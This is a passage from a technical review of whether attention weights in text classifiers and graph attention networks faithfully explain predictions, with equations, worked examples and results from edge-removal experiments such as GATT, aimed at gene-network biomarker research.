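Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, approached the question mathematically. They studied a text classifier with one attention layer, simple enough to write down exactly what each explanation method computes. With a single attention head, its output is

$$f(x) = \sum_t \alpha_t\, W_\ell v_t$$

where α<sub>t</sub> is the attention weight on word *t*, *v<sub>t</sub>* is the vector that the layer passes on for that word (its value vector), and *W<sub>ℓ</sub>* is the final layer, which turns the sum into a score. A positive score means a positive review.

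A word thus adds α<sub>t</sub>*W<sub>ℓ</sub>v<sub>t</sub>* to the score, so its effect depends on *W<sub>ℓ</sub>v<sub>t</sub>* as well as on its attention weight. Suppose one word has a weight of 0.6 and a *W<sub>ℓ</sub>v<sub>t</sub>* of 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.3 and a *W<sub>ℓ</sub>v<sub>t</sub>* of −1.0. The first adds 0.06 to the score, while the second subtracts 0.30, which is five times the effect with half the attention. If *W<sub>ℓ</sub>v<sub>t</sub>* is zero, the word adds nothing, however high its weight.

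Lopardo and colleagues derived the gradient with respect to the word's input vector *e<sub>t</sub>*:

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t\left[\,W_v^{T} W_\ell^{T} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,W_\ell\Big(v_t - \sum_s \alpha_s v_s\Big) W_k^{T} q\,\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the word's effect through its own value vector, which the matrix *W<sub>v</sub>* produces. The second is its effect on the attention weights, which depend on the matrix *W<sub>k</sub>*, a query vector *q* and the vectors' dimension *d*. Because α<sub>t</sub> multiplies the whole expression, words with more attention tend to have larger gradients in a model like this. This helps explain why Jain and Wallace found good agreement with their simple encoder. Lopardo and colleagues caution that this relationship need not hold in deeper models.

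They also analysed LIME, a method that deletes random words many times and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in the output. For a long text with no repeated words, LIME's score for a word is approximately

$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\,W_\ell\left(\alpha_t v_t - \alpha_{h,t}\, v_{h,t}\right)$$

where *h* marks the placeholder that replaces a deleted word. LIME therefore takes account of the value vector, the final layer and the direction of the effect, all of which the attention weight omits. It also depends on the choice of placeholder, so it is not a neutral standard either. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that such methods are more informative than attention alone, though no method is entirely satisfactory. Their proofs cover one layer without the nonlinear steps that most networks have.

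### Where the question stands now

The 2019 experiments are dated in one respect, because transformers, which stack many attention layers with many heads each, have replaced recurrent networks in most language models. Newer work is mostly about how to derive reliable explanations from attention weights.

In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) multiplied each attention weight by the relative size of the value vector and by how closely its direction matched the layer's output. They deleted the highest-ranked words from four language models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured how much worse the models predicted text. Of the four measures they compared, raw attention was the least faithful and theirs was the most. One reason to look beyond raw weights is that transformers often give heavy attention to the first word of a text, even though it contributes very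 little to the output.

Amogel and the Alzheimer's study average the weights over heads. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, report that this average identifies the influential parts of a text well in some language models and badly in others. To weight the heads instead of averaging them equally, they deleted random parts of 2,000 training texts, 32 times each, and fitted one coefficient per head to predict the effects. On new texts, the weighted combination matched methods that need many deletions for every text, even in a model where the plain average did poorly. So the attention weights contain information about what the model relies on, but extracting it took deletion experiments. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to images, with 1,152 heads, whereas Ali's network has three.

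In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention weights on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24% instead of removing attention. They found no effect on retrieval from context in two small language models, early signs of harm in a third, and a mixed effect that came to about zero in a fourth. The evidence is thin because they confirmed the increase only over short distances and used only two random seeds for some models.

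Some recent results support attention as explanation. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that the formal case against it is mistaken, and that a component of the weights called efficient attention plays a causal role in tasks that depend on context. *CVTA* (2026), which presents a model for predicting irregular time series, adapts Serrano and Smith's test. Masking the three least-attended variables had almost no effect on the model's errors, and the paper concludes that the weights are faithful. However, comparing the top three variables with the bottom three is a fairly easy test to pass, and ranking the variables by gradient might have done even better.

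*Concept Graph Convolutions* (Magister and Liò, 2026) still describes the question as contested among graph researchers, but the disagreement is narrower than the paper titles of 2019 suggest. Hardly anyone now defends the raw weights as a sufficient explanation, and the results for simple encoders, learned combinations of heads and *CVTA* make it hard to maintain that the weights are meaningless. How informative they are depends on the architecture and the data, so researchers have to test the model they use.

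### From sentences to graphs

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) notes that people can read attention as an explanation in a GAT just as they do in a language model. Both use a softmax to form a weighted sum, so the uniform-attention baseline is easy to reproduce in a GAT by giving each of a node's *d* neighbours a weight of 1/*d*, retraining, and comparing the results. A GCN is close to this baseline, though its fixed weights also depend on the neighbours' degrees. In the COVID-19 study by Keicher and colleagues, attention improved the AUC by much less than the results varied between repetitions, so it is unclear whether the network needed attention.

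Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to alternative attention weights found separately for each prediction is even stronger for graphs. A network like Ali's computes tens of thousands of weights per prediction, so a search would almost certainly find different weights that give the same prediction for a single patient. Alternative weights from a network trained on all the patients would be much stronger evidence against treating attention as an explanation.

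The results on mixing are harder to apply to graph networks. In the first layer of a GAT, each weight applies to a single gene's own features. This resembles the models without an encoder, where attention did best. By the second layer, the features are mixed. In a graph as dense as Ali's, two layers could spread information across most of the genes, which would make the model more like a recurrent network.

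The biggest difference is which items the weights compare. The text classifiers of 2019 computed one set of weights over the whole input (or over all its sentences) just before the prediction, so every item competed with every other. The retinal network of Chanda and colleagues is similar, because its hub attends to every patch. But in a gene network like Ali's, each gene has its own set of weights covering only the neighbours the researcher gave it, and the final averaging step treats all genes equally. Two genes with no neighbour in common never compete for attention, so ranking one above the other relies on a comparison the network never computed.

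## What can an attention weight fail to show by construction?

Some weaknesses of attention rankings follow from the equations of the GAT layer, so more patients or longer training would not remove them. The equations also show what a ranking leaves out, and in several cases a researcher could restore the missing information with simple arithmetic.

### Weight times value

Like the words in Lopardo and colleagues' text classifier, each neighbour in a GAT contributes its attention weight multiplied by its value, which here is its transformed features, *Wh<sub>j</sub>*. Suppose a gene has three neighbours, and take just one of the numbers in their transformed features. In this invented example, the layer's output is −0.04:

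| Neighbour | Attention weight | Value | Contribution | Change in output if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | −0.21 |
| C | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.1 | −4.0 | −0.40 | +0.44 |

D's contribution is the largest in magnitude, followed by C's and then B's, which is the reverse of their order by attention. D also shifts the output in the opposite direction from B and C.

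A neighbour's contribution differs from the effect of removing it, because the softmax shares out the removed neighbour's weight among the rest. Let *y* be the output and *v<sub>j</sub>* the value of neighbour *j*. Without *j*, the other weights add up to only 1 − α<sub>j</sub>, so the softmax scales them up to make the total 1 again:

$$y_{-j} = \frac{y - \alpha_j v_j}{1-\alpha_j} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad y_{-j} - y = \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(y - v_j)$$

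For B, this is 0.6/0.4 × (−0.04 − 0.1) = −0.21. By this measure C comes first, narrowly ahead of D. The change also equals α<sub>j</sub>(*y<sub>−j</sub>* − *v<sub>j</sub>*), the attention weight multiplied by the difference between the weighted average of the other neighbours and this neighbour's value. If the two are equal, removing the neighbour changes nothing, even if its weight is 0.9.

Language models store a value vector for every word they have read, and engineers use the same formula to find the least useful ones, which can be deleted to save memory. *DropKV* (Zhang, Gurses and colleagues, 2026) ranks words by the formula. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) also derives it, and concludes that attention alone is insufficient because a word matters only if its value also differs from the current output. *CAOTE* (2025) gives an example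 in which including the values changes which word to delete. *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator* (2024) reports that the most heavily attended words often have small value vectors.

Ranking by attention may still be a reasonable approximation in some models. Bilal and colleagues got most of their improvement from better estimates of which later words would attend to the stored ones, and only a little from the deletion formula. The same may not hold for a GAT trained on gene expression, but checking takes little compute because a single pass through the network produces every number the formula needs.

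The effect of removing several neighbours also isn't the sum of the effects of removing each one. Removing both C and D from the example leaves only B, so the output becomes 0.1, a change of 0.14. This is much smaller than the change from removing either one alone, because their effects partly cancel. Finding the set of words whose removal changes the output least is computationally intractable in general, so Zhang and colleagues score words one at a time. They prove that this works reasonably well if the weights are small and the effects point in broadly similar directions. The condition on directions held in 77% to 91% of the cases they checked, depending on the language model. Scores for single genes may likewise misjudge a panel of 20 genes as a whole.

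### Why the number of neighbours matters

The attention weights at each receiving node add up to 1, so their average depends on how many neighbours the node has. A weight of 0.1 is half an equal share among 5 neighbours, but five times an equal share among 50. These counts include the gene itself if the layer lets it attend to itself. Veličković and colleagues introduced the softmax to make scores "easily comparable across different nodes", but the resulting weights are only comparable between neighbours of the same receiving node.

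The softmax also discards the overall level of the raw scores. Three neighbours each get a weight of one third whether their raw scores are all 5 or all 0. The weights on a gene's neighbours always sum to one, even if none of those neighbours is relevant.

These properties can produce a ranking even if the network has learned nothing. Suppose every node gives all its neighbours equal attention. The sum and average of the attention that node *j* receives are then

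$$\text{sum}_j = \sum_{i:\, j \in N_i} \frac{1}{d_i}, \qquad \text{average}_j = \frac{1}{d_j}\sum_{i:\, j \in N_i} \frac{1}{d_i}$$

If gene H has 30 neighbours, each with 10 neighbours of its own, H receives a total attention of 3.0 and an average of 0.1. If gene E has only two neighbours, each with two neighbours, E receives a total of 1.0 and an average of 0.5. H ranks higher by total and E ranks higher by average, but neither ranking has anything to do with disease.

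The sum is higher for hubs whose neighbours have fewer connections than they do. A hub joined only to equally large hubs would receive a total of 1, the same as E. The average does not depend on a gene's own degree, but it is higher for genes whose neighbours have few connections. Amogel uses the sum, so a hub can rank near the top of its list for no biological reason.

Jeong and colleagues multiply each weight by the receiving node's degree, which removes part of the problem. Under equal attention, averaging the scaled weights would give every gene the same score, though summing them would still favour hubs. The range of a scaled weight still depends on neighbourhood size, since it can approach 30 in a neighbourhood of 30 but only 2 in a neighbourhood of two. A researcher could also calculate the ranking that equal attention would give on the same graph and report how far the trained network's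 ranking departs from it.

### One order for every receiving node

Attention weights seem to describe relationships between pairs, such as how much gene B matters to gene A. In the original GAT they do so only to a limited extent. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, proved that all the nodes in a graph rank their shared neighbours in the same order. The learned vector *a* has one half that multiplies the receiving node's features and another that multiplies the neighbour's, so the raw score splits into two parts:

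$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}(r_i + s_j), \qquad r_i = a_1^{T} W h_i, \quad s_j = a_2^{T} W h_j$$

For a given receiving node, *r<sub>i</sub>* is the same for every neighbour. LeakyReLU and softmax both preserve order, so the neighbour with the highest *s<sub>j</sub>* always gets the most attention. The receiving node affects only how sharply the weights differ. For example, suppose A and B each have only two neighbours, genes C and D, whose *s* values are 1 and 0. If *r* is 1 for A, the raw scores are 2 and 1, and the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If *r* is −3 for B, LeakyReLU shrinks the scores to −0.4 and −0.6, and the weights are 0.55 and 0.45.

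Brody and colleagues call this static attention. It applies to each head separately, so two heads can rank the same neighbors differently. *Convolution, attention and structure embedding* (2019) had already described the cause in other terms. The GAT scoring formula omits a term, included in a more general formula, that multiplies the features of the two nodes together. A high weight on B from A is therefore poor evidence of an interaction specific to A and B, because B would also rank above the same neighbors for any other gene.

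To show the practical cost, Brody and colleagues built a puzzle in which each of several nodes has to find the one neighbour that carries the same letter and read off its number. A GAT with one head could not solve the puzzle even on its training data. Eight heads were enough to fit the training data, but did poorly on new examples. They then changed the order of operations to produce a version called GATv2:

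$$e_{ij} = a^{T}\,\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\left(W\,[\,h_i \,\|\, h_j\,]\right)$$

GATv2 solved the puzzle perfectly with one head. It applies the nonlinear step before the vector *a* reduces the result to one number, so the two nodes' features can interact. Suppose each node has a single feature *x*, and *W* computes both *x<sub>i</sub>* − *x<sub>j</sub>* and *x<sub>j</sub>* − *x<sub>i</sub>*. If both entries of *a* are −1, the raw score is −0.8 times the absolute difference between the two features. If two nodes with features of 1 and 3 each have one neighbour with a feature of 1 and another with a feature of 3, each node would give a weight of 0.83 to the neighbour that matches it, whereas no single head in the original GAT can make both nodes favour their match.

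Magister and Liò chose static attention for their network because one global ranking is easier to interpret than a separate ranking for every node. Brody and colleagues accept that static attention is sufficient if some nodes really are influential throughout the graph. Biomarker researchers are looking for something like that, so static attention may suit their work, and it would then make sense to rank the nodes by *s<sub>j</sub>* directly. Within one head, layer and participant, *s<sub>j</sub>* is comparable across the whole graph and avoids the softmax's dependence on the number of neighbours, although it still omits the values.

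#### When each gene has one number

In networks like Ali's, each node starts with a single expression value *x<sub>j</sub>*. In the first layer, *W* is therefore a single column of numbers, and *s<sub>j</sub>* is *cx<sub>j</sub>*, where *c* is one learned number. Because attention is static, a head in this layer ranks every gene's neighbours by expression value, from highest to lowest if *c* is positive and from lowest to highest if *c* is negative. Training sets the direction and affects how steeply the weights fall, but it cannot make a head favour one particular gene.

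In such a layer, the gene with the most attention can still contribute the least. If *c* is negative, neighbours with values of 0.1, 1 and 4 could have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their contributions would be 0.06, 0.3 and 0.4.

A ranking of genes by first-layer attention may therefore mostly reflect which genes have high or low expression compared with the other genes in their neighbourhoods. Anyone could test this by comparing that ranking with one based on average expression, which needs no neural network. If first-layer attention differs between patients and controls, an ordinary comparison of expression between the groups might find the same genes more directly.

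The result depends on the original formula with no edge term. Some networks add information about the edge, such as the strength of a correlation, to the raw score, which can change the order. GATv2 can favour intermediate values. Later layers and the first layer of a typical brain network have many features per node, so a head there can learn a less obvious ordering, but the ordering is still static unless the network uses a different formula.

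### Correlated neighbours

If genes B and C have the same value *v*, together they contribute (α<sub>B</sub> + α<sub>C</sub>)*v*. Only the total of their weights matters, so weights of 0.5 and 0.1 give the same output as 0.1 and 0.5. More generally, changing each weight by some amount δ<sub>j</sub> leaves the output unchanged whenever

$$\sum_j \delta_j = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_j \delta_j v_j = 0$$

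If each value vector contains *m* numbers, alternative weights must meet *m* + 1 conditions to sum to 1 and leave the output unchanged. A node with more than *m* + 1 neighbours therefore always has alternative weights that give exactly the same output. When each gene starts with one expression value, all the value vectors in the first layer are multiples of the same vector, so three neighbours are enough. For expression values of 1, 2 and 3, the weighted average is 2 whether the middle gene has the highest weight (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) or the lowest (0.4, 0.2, 0.4).

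Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here, because a network may not be able to produce the alternative weights. In the first layer of an original GAT with one feature per gene, a head can only rank neighbours in ascending or descending order of that feature, so it could not produce either set of weights in the last example. If two neighbours have identical features, any GAT without an edge term gives them the same raw score and therefore the same weight.

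Attention weights are ambiguous when neighbours differ in ways that the rest of the network ignores. Suppose B and C have transformed features (1, 0) and (1, 1), and later layers use only the first number. A head can give C a raw score two points above or below B's, depending on the sign of one entry in *a*. The weights on B and C are 0.12 and 0.88 in the first case, and 0.88 and 0.12 in the second. The first number of the output is 1 in both cases. Two trained networks could therefore rank B and C in opposite orders and make the same predictions, and the diagnoses in the training data would provide no basis for preferring either order.

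This is a particular concern in biology because researchers often build the graph from correlations, so nodes with overlapping information end up in the same neighbourhoods. At the threshold Ali used, a correlation of 0.6, two genes share only 36% of their variance, but the overlap is much greater for genes that the same regulator controls closely.

Similar genes also dilute one another's attention weights. Suppose gene B has a raw score of 1 and the only other gene in the neighbourhood has a score of 0. B then gets a weight of 0.73. If the neighbourhood gains three more genes with the same features as B, each of the four gets only 0.23, although together they get 0.92. B would fall in a ranking of individual genes even though its group's total weight rose. Adding up the attention within groups of co-expressed genes would avoid this, but it would identify only a candidate group, and choosing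 one gene to measure would require other evidence.

### Self-attention and pooling

A gene can also influence the prediction when no other gene pays attention to it. As Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, note, graph attention layers always include a connection from each node to itself. The weight on this connection, the self-weight, is whatever remains of the total of 1 after the other neighbours have taken their share. If the network then averages all *n* nodes to make a diagnosis, and we ignore the nonlinear step, the average after one layer is

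$$z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, W h_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j c_j\, W h_j, \qquad c_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ij}$$

The number *c<sub>j</sub>* is the total attention that gene *j* receives, including its self-weight. Suppose gene X has a self-weight of 0.9 and receives 0.01 from each of five other genes, while gene Y has a self-weight of 0.05 and receives 0.1 from each of five. A study that counts only attention from other genes would score Y at 0.5 and X at 0.05, but the full totals are 0.55 and 0.95, so X's features have the greater weight in the average.

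This calculation supports summing attention more than averaging it, at least in a one-layer network with mean pooling. Summing favors hubs, and a hub's features do enter the pooled average more often, so a ranking with hubs at the top may describe the model correctly. But the hubs would rank high because of the edges the researcher chose, and the disease might have nothing to do with it. With more layers, a gene's features can reach the output by several routes, and Shin and colleagues account for this by multiplying the weights along each route.

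A GAT may also give weight to neighbours because it cannot avoid doing so. In the original GAT, this follows from static attention, since a node's ranking of its neighbours includes the node itself. If A and B are connected and *s<sub>B</sub>* is higher than *s<sub>A</sub>*, A must give B more weight than it gives itself. Even if its neighbours are useless, a node can give itself the largest weight only if it has the highest *s* in its neighbourhood.

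In *GATE*, Mustafa and Burkholz (2024) found a similar problem in GATv2. They took a citation network, assigned each node one of seven labels at random, and used that label as the node's features. The neighbours then contained no useful information, and a node only had to copy its own features. A GATv2 with one layer reached a test accuracy of 99.8%, but accuracy fell to 52.8% with two layers and 32.1% with five, because the network kept mixing in the neighbours' features. In this task, attention on a neighbour therefore did not show that the neighbour was informative.

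Their explanation is that ignoring all neighbours requires very large attention parameters. *Are GATs Out of Balance?* (2023) had derived a law that ties the size of these parameters to that of the network's other weights throughout training, which makes such large values hard to reach. Mustafa and Burkholz solved the problem by giving each layer separate attention parameters for a node's own features and those of its neighbours. Their five-layer network reached 99.9% on the same task.

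On roman-empire, a benchmark of real data, GATv2 scored 26.1%, while an ordinary neural network that ignored the graph scored 65.1%. In a second comparison, a GAT with standard additions such as skip connections (which carry a node's features past a layer unchanged) reached 80.9%. The problem is therefore less severe in some practical designs, but skip connections also give features another route to the output that attention weights do not record.

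### When does attention find useful neighbours?

Whether the weights tend to pick out useful neighbours depends on the kind of noise in the data. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Attention is Not Always Beneficial*, studied random graphs with two groups of nodes. Two nodes have a connection with probability *p* if they belong to the same group and a lower probability *q* if they do not. Each node has one feature, which averages μ in one group and −μ in the other, with a standard deviation of σ. Ma and colleagues define two kinds of noise:

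$$\text{structure noise} = \frac{p+q}{p-q}, \qquad \text{feature noise} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

One analysis examined a simple attention rule that gives more weight to a neighbour if its feature has the same sign as the receiving node's. When structure noise is high and feature noise is low, this rule improves classification because the features indicate which edges to trust. When feature noise is high and structure noise is low, it makes classification worse than plain averaging. A node whose feature has the wrong sign by chance gives more weight to neighbours with the same wrong sign, so its error persists, whereas plain averaging lets errors cancel as the number of neighbours grows.

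Their rule was fixed, whereas a GAT learns its weights, but they found the same pattern with trained networks on three citation datasets. A GAT beat a GCN on the original features but fell behind as they added noise. This matters for gene expression, where each gene may be only slightly informative about a disease and the measurements contain error. The theory doesn't establish which case applies to a given study, partly because it is about classifying nodes, whereas diagnosis usually means classifying a whole graph.

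*Rethinking Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proves an upper bound on the gap between a two-layer GAT's performance on training data and on new data. The bound grows with a measure of the complexity of the structure that the attention weights create in each layer. This structure changes during training as the network concentrates its attention on some edges or spreads it out. The result gives a reason why selective attention might help prediction, but it does not imply that the selected edges are biologically correct.

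*Graph Attention Network for Node Regression on Random Geometric Graphs* (Laha, Liu and Austern, 2026) proves a stronger result in favour of attention. In the paper's model, the data contain only a noisy version of each node's true features. Some edges join nodes with similar true features, and others are random. When the random edges greatly outnumber those between similar nodes, a suitable attention rule predicts better than any network of fixed depth that averages neighbours without attention.

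But Laha and colleagues' rule, unlike a standard GAT, splits each node's features into two halves, using one half to decide which neighbours to keep and averaging the other. They did this because choosing neighbours by the same noisy numbers that the layer then averages would favour those whose measurement errors happen to agree, which would bias the result. A standard GAT computes both the score and the value from *Wh<sub>j</sub>*. So in a head that favours high expression, a measurement error that makes a gene look more active in one participant will increase both its attention weight and its value.

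## Do attention weights predict what changes when the model is intervened on?

The equations show what attention weights can leave out, but measuring how much they leave out in a trained network requires experiments. Researchers alter one part of the graph or of the calculation and check whether altering the edges with the highest attention weights changes the output most. The result depends heavily on how they combine the weights from different layers and which version of the GAT they test.

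### Altering edges and measuring the effect

Shin and colleagues trained graph neural networks to classify nodes in seven public graphs: four citation networks and three networks of university web pages. They picked 100 nodes at random from each graph. For every edge that could affect a chosen node's prediction, they computed a score from the attention weights, altered only that edge, and recorded how much the probability of the predicted class fell. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the scores and the drops in probability. A correlation near 1 means that the two rise together in a straight line, and random scores should give about 0. They also used the AUC to measure how well the scores identified the edges whose alteration changed the predicted class.

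The effects of cutting edges one at a time do not add up to the effect of cutting them as a group. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) proved in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* that the output of a GCN with more than one graph layer is not linear in its edges, even for small changes. Suppose information reaches gene A only by passing from C to B and then from B to A. Cutting either edge blocks all of it, so each edge appears responsible for the whole effect. If there is also a second route, cutting one edge may change nothing.

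Other tests remove items cumulatively, from the top of the ranking down. *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* (2026) did this with a GAT whose nodes are image regions. Removing the regions with the most outgoing attention lowered the model's confidence about five times as much as removing regions at random, while removing those with the least had little effect until most nodes were gone. This is a good result for attention, although random order is a weak baseline. In Serrano and Smith's text classifiers, ranking by attention also usually worked better than random order, but less well than ranking by gradients.

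### What does it mean to remove an edge?

A researcher can delete an edge from the graph, and the softmax then redistributes its weight among the remaining neighbours. Alternatively, the researcher can keep the edge and block only its message, which leaves every other weight unchanged. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) show in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* that these two interventions can favour different rankings.

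In the three-neighbour example from the previous section, which neighbour matters most depends on the intervention. Blocking D's message changes the output by 0.40, compared with 0.30 for C, so D matters most. But deleting C's edge changes the output by 0.45, compared with 0.44 for D, so C matters most by that measure.

Di Mauro and colleagues measured how often this matters in trained networks. They scored edges with integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient as a gate on each edge opens gradually from 0 to 1. They built one ranking by gating the edge itself and another by gating only its message, then tested both rankings under each kind of removal. In 10 of 11 combinations of dataset and network (eight GCNs and three GATv2s), how the rankings compared depended on the kind of removal. In nine, each ranking did better under the kind it was built with. The two interventions must agree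 in a network where each node just adds up its neighbours' messages, and they did agree when the team tested such a network as a control.

Di Mauro and colleagues do not call either intervention the right one. Deleting the edge suits a question about the relation between two genes, while blocking the message suits a question about the information one gene passes to another. If a study reports only that it "removed" its top edges, readers cannot tell whether it deleted them or blocked their messages.

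### Graphs unlike the training data

Removing an edge may also produce a graph unlike any the network was trained on. If the prediction then changes, the edge may have been important, or the network may just behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs.

Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) demonstrated this in *GInX-Eval* with a network trained to classify molecules as toxic or non-toxic. They gave it only the fragments of toxic molecules that an explanation method had marked as important. The network's internal representations of these fragments were closer to those of non-toxic molecules, and it classified them as non-toxic, even though they were valid toxic fragments. A standard faithfulness score would count this error against the explanation.

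Faithfulness scores can rank bad explanations above good ones. Amara and colleagues found that random explanations scored highest on one synthetic dataset. On a dataset of handwritten digits converted to graphs, the highest score went to a deliberately inverted explanation, which gave the lowest values to the edges known to be important.

Their remedy is to remove a fraction of the top edges from every graph, train the network a little further on the reduced graphs, and then measure its accuracy. If accuracy still falls, the missing edges carried information that the network could not recover elsewhere. By this test, many popular methods, including gradient-based ones, did no better than random. But the further training changes the network, so the result reflects what the data contain more than what the original network relied on. The test can also miss edges that duplicate each other, since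 accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

Gene networks like Ali's are especially prone to this problem. Every participant has the same edges, so deleting any edge produces a graph unlike any in the training data. Brain graphs usually differ between people, so a single missing connection should be less unusual.

Shin and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by keeping every edge in the graph and setting one edge's raw attention score to zero before the softmax, so the weights in the neighbourhood still add up to 1, as they do in normal use.

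### GATT and the computation tree

Researchers usually score an edge by averaging its attention weights over heads and layers, as Amogel does. Shin and colleagues argue that this ignores how information reaches the node whose prediction is being explained. Their proposed method, GATT, accounts for the path that information takes to that node.

They start by drawing the calculation as a tree with the target node at the root. Each node branches into its neighbours and itself, with one level of branching for each layer of the network. The same edge can appear at several places in this tree. In a two-layer network, for example, the edge from node 40 to node 27 affects node 27's prediction twice. In the second layer, node 27 takes in node 40's features. In the first layer, node 27 also takes in node 40's features, and it then passes the result to itself in the second.

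An edge further away appears less often. The edge from node 70 to node 40 can affect node 27 only through the first layer, because what node 40 receives in the second layer arrives too late to reach node 27.

GATT finds every place where the edge appears, multiplies its attention weight there by all the weights between that place and the root, and adds up the results. If **A**<sup>(m)</sup> is the matrix of attention weights in layer *m*, with one row for each receiving node, the score of the edge from *j* to *i* for target node *v* in a network of *L* layers is

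$$\phi^{v}_{ij} = \sum_{m=1}^{L} \left[A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(m+1)}\right]_{vi}\,\alpha^{(m)}_{ij}$$

For the last layer there is nothing left to multiply, so the bracket is 1 if *i* is the target node and 0 otherwise.

In Shin and colleagues' example, node 27 gives node 40 a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second, where it also gives itself 0.25. The score counts node 40's second-layer weight in full but multiplies its first-layer weight by 0.25, because node 27 keeps only that fraction of its own earlier features. The result is 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.475.

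Suppose the edge from 70 to 40 has a weight of 0.9 in both layers (both numbers are invented). Plain averaging scores it at 0.9, above the 0.575 it gives the edge from 40 to 27. GATT drops the irrelevant second-layer weight and multiplies the first-layer weight by the 0.25 that node 27 gives node 40. The resulting score of 0.225 is lower than GATT's score for the edge from 40 to 27.

GATT resembles the matrix product that Keicher and colleagues used for COVID-19 patients, but GATT scores edges, while their product scores the patients the information came from. Both methods use only attention weights, so they omit the values that the weights multiply.

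### How well the scores predicted the effects

These are the correlations between the scores and the fall in confidence for networks with two layers and one attention head:

| Dataset | GAT, plain averaging | GAT, GATT | GATv2, plain averaging | GATv2, GATT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Citeseer | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Pubmed | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Arxiv | 0.08 | 0.78 | −0.06 | 0.05 |
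| Cornell | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Texas | 0.37 | 0.78 | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| Wisconsin | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

In the original GAT, attention weights from the same trained network were nearly useless or highly informative depending on the calculation applied to them. This is a problem for studies that average them over layers. On Cora, a network of scientific papers, plain averaging even gave slightly negative rank correlations (−0.12 and −0.18), so it ordered the edges slightly worse than chance.

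GATT's rank correlations were lower than its Pearson correlations on some datasets. On Arxiv, its Spearman correlation was 0.26 and its Pearson correlation was 0.78. GATT probably identified a few very influential edges and ordered the rest poorly. That may be good enough for someone who wants the top 20 of several thousand edges.

Adding attention heads lowered the correlation only slightly in two-layer networks. With three layers, going from one head to eight lowered the correlation on Pubmed from 0.85 to 0.60.

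Most of the gain disappeared in GATv2. GAT and GATv2 both classified about 82% of Cora's papers correctly, so poorer predictions do not explain the difference. Two versions of SuperGAT, another attention network, had similarly low correlations on Cora, 0.13 and 0.17. Shin and colleagues attribute the drop in GATv2 to the original GAT's static attention, which makes its weights behave more predictably.

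GATT still did well in GATv2 at identifying the edges that changed the predicted class when altered, with an AUC of 0.96 on Cora against 0.62 for plain averaging. However, this measure seems unstable. Random scores should have an AUC of about 0.5, but theirs was 0.13 on Pubmed with GATv2, which suggests that very few alterations changed a prediction.

Diagnosis usually requires classifying a whole graph, and there is less evidence for that task. Shin and colleagues summed the GATT scores over all target nodes and tested the totals on two datasets. For molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, the AUC for predicting a changed classification was 0.87, compared with 0.47 for plain averaging. For hospital contact networks, where the task was to tell doctors from nurses, the AUC was 0.60, compared with 0.57.

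### What the correlations leave open

Setting a raw score to zero is an odd intervention, because zero has no special meaning in a softmax. In the first section's example, gene A's neighbours B, C and D had raw scores of 2.0, 1.0 and −0.1, and weights of 0.67, 0.25 and 0.08. Setting B's score to zero lowers its weight to 0.22. Setting D's score to zero raises its weight slightly, to 0.09. If all three raw scores had been 2 lower, the weights would have been the same, but B's score would already have been zero, so the test would have shown no effect for B.

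The test also changes edges with high positive raw scores the most, and these tend to be the edges with high attention. Part of any correlation between attention and effect may therefore come from the size of the change. This cannot explain why GATT scores higher than plain averaging, since both were evaluated with the same test, but it makes 0.85 hard to interpret as a measure of faithfulness.

Setting raw scores to zero may also contribute to the drop in GATv2. LeakyReLU keeps the original GAT's negative raw scores close to zero, but GATv2's can be far below it. If three neighbours each have a raw score of −5, setting one score to zero raises that neighbour's weight from 0.33 to 0.99, the opposite of the intended effect. Repeating the experiment by deleting edges or blocking messages instead would show whether GATv2's weights are as uninformative as they seem.

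It is also unclear how much of GATT's success comes from attention. The formula favours edges near the target node, and those edges would matter in any graph network. If node 27 and its neighbours each had equal attention weights on all their incoming edges, the edge from 40 to 27 would still score 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.31, and the edge from 70 to 40 could score no more than 0.08. Chaszczewicz warns that a method can score well trivially by selecting the nearest nodes or by following random walks through the graph, and GATT with equal attention is a random-walk score.

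Shin and colleagues tested two simpler versions of GATT. One added up the attention weights wherever the edge appeared in the tree, without multiplying by the later weights. With two layers, it scored 0.77 on Cora, against 0.85 for GATT, so knowing where an edge sits in the tree accounts for much of the improvement. The multiplication mattered more with three layers, where the simpler version scored 0.64 and GATT scored 0.86. Neither simpler version replaced the learned weights with equal ones, the comparison that would isolate what the network's attention adds.

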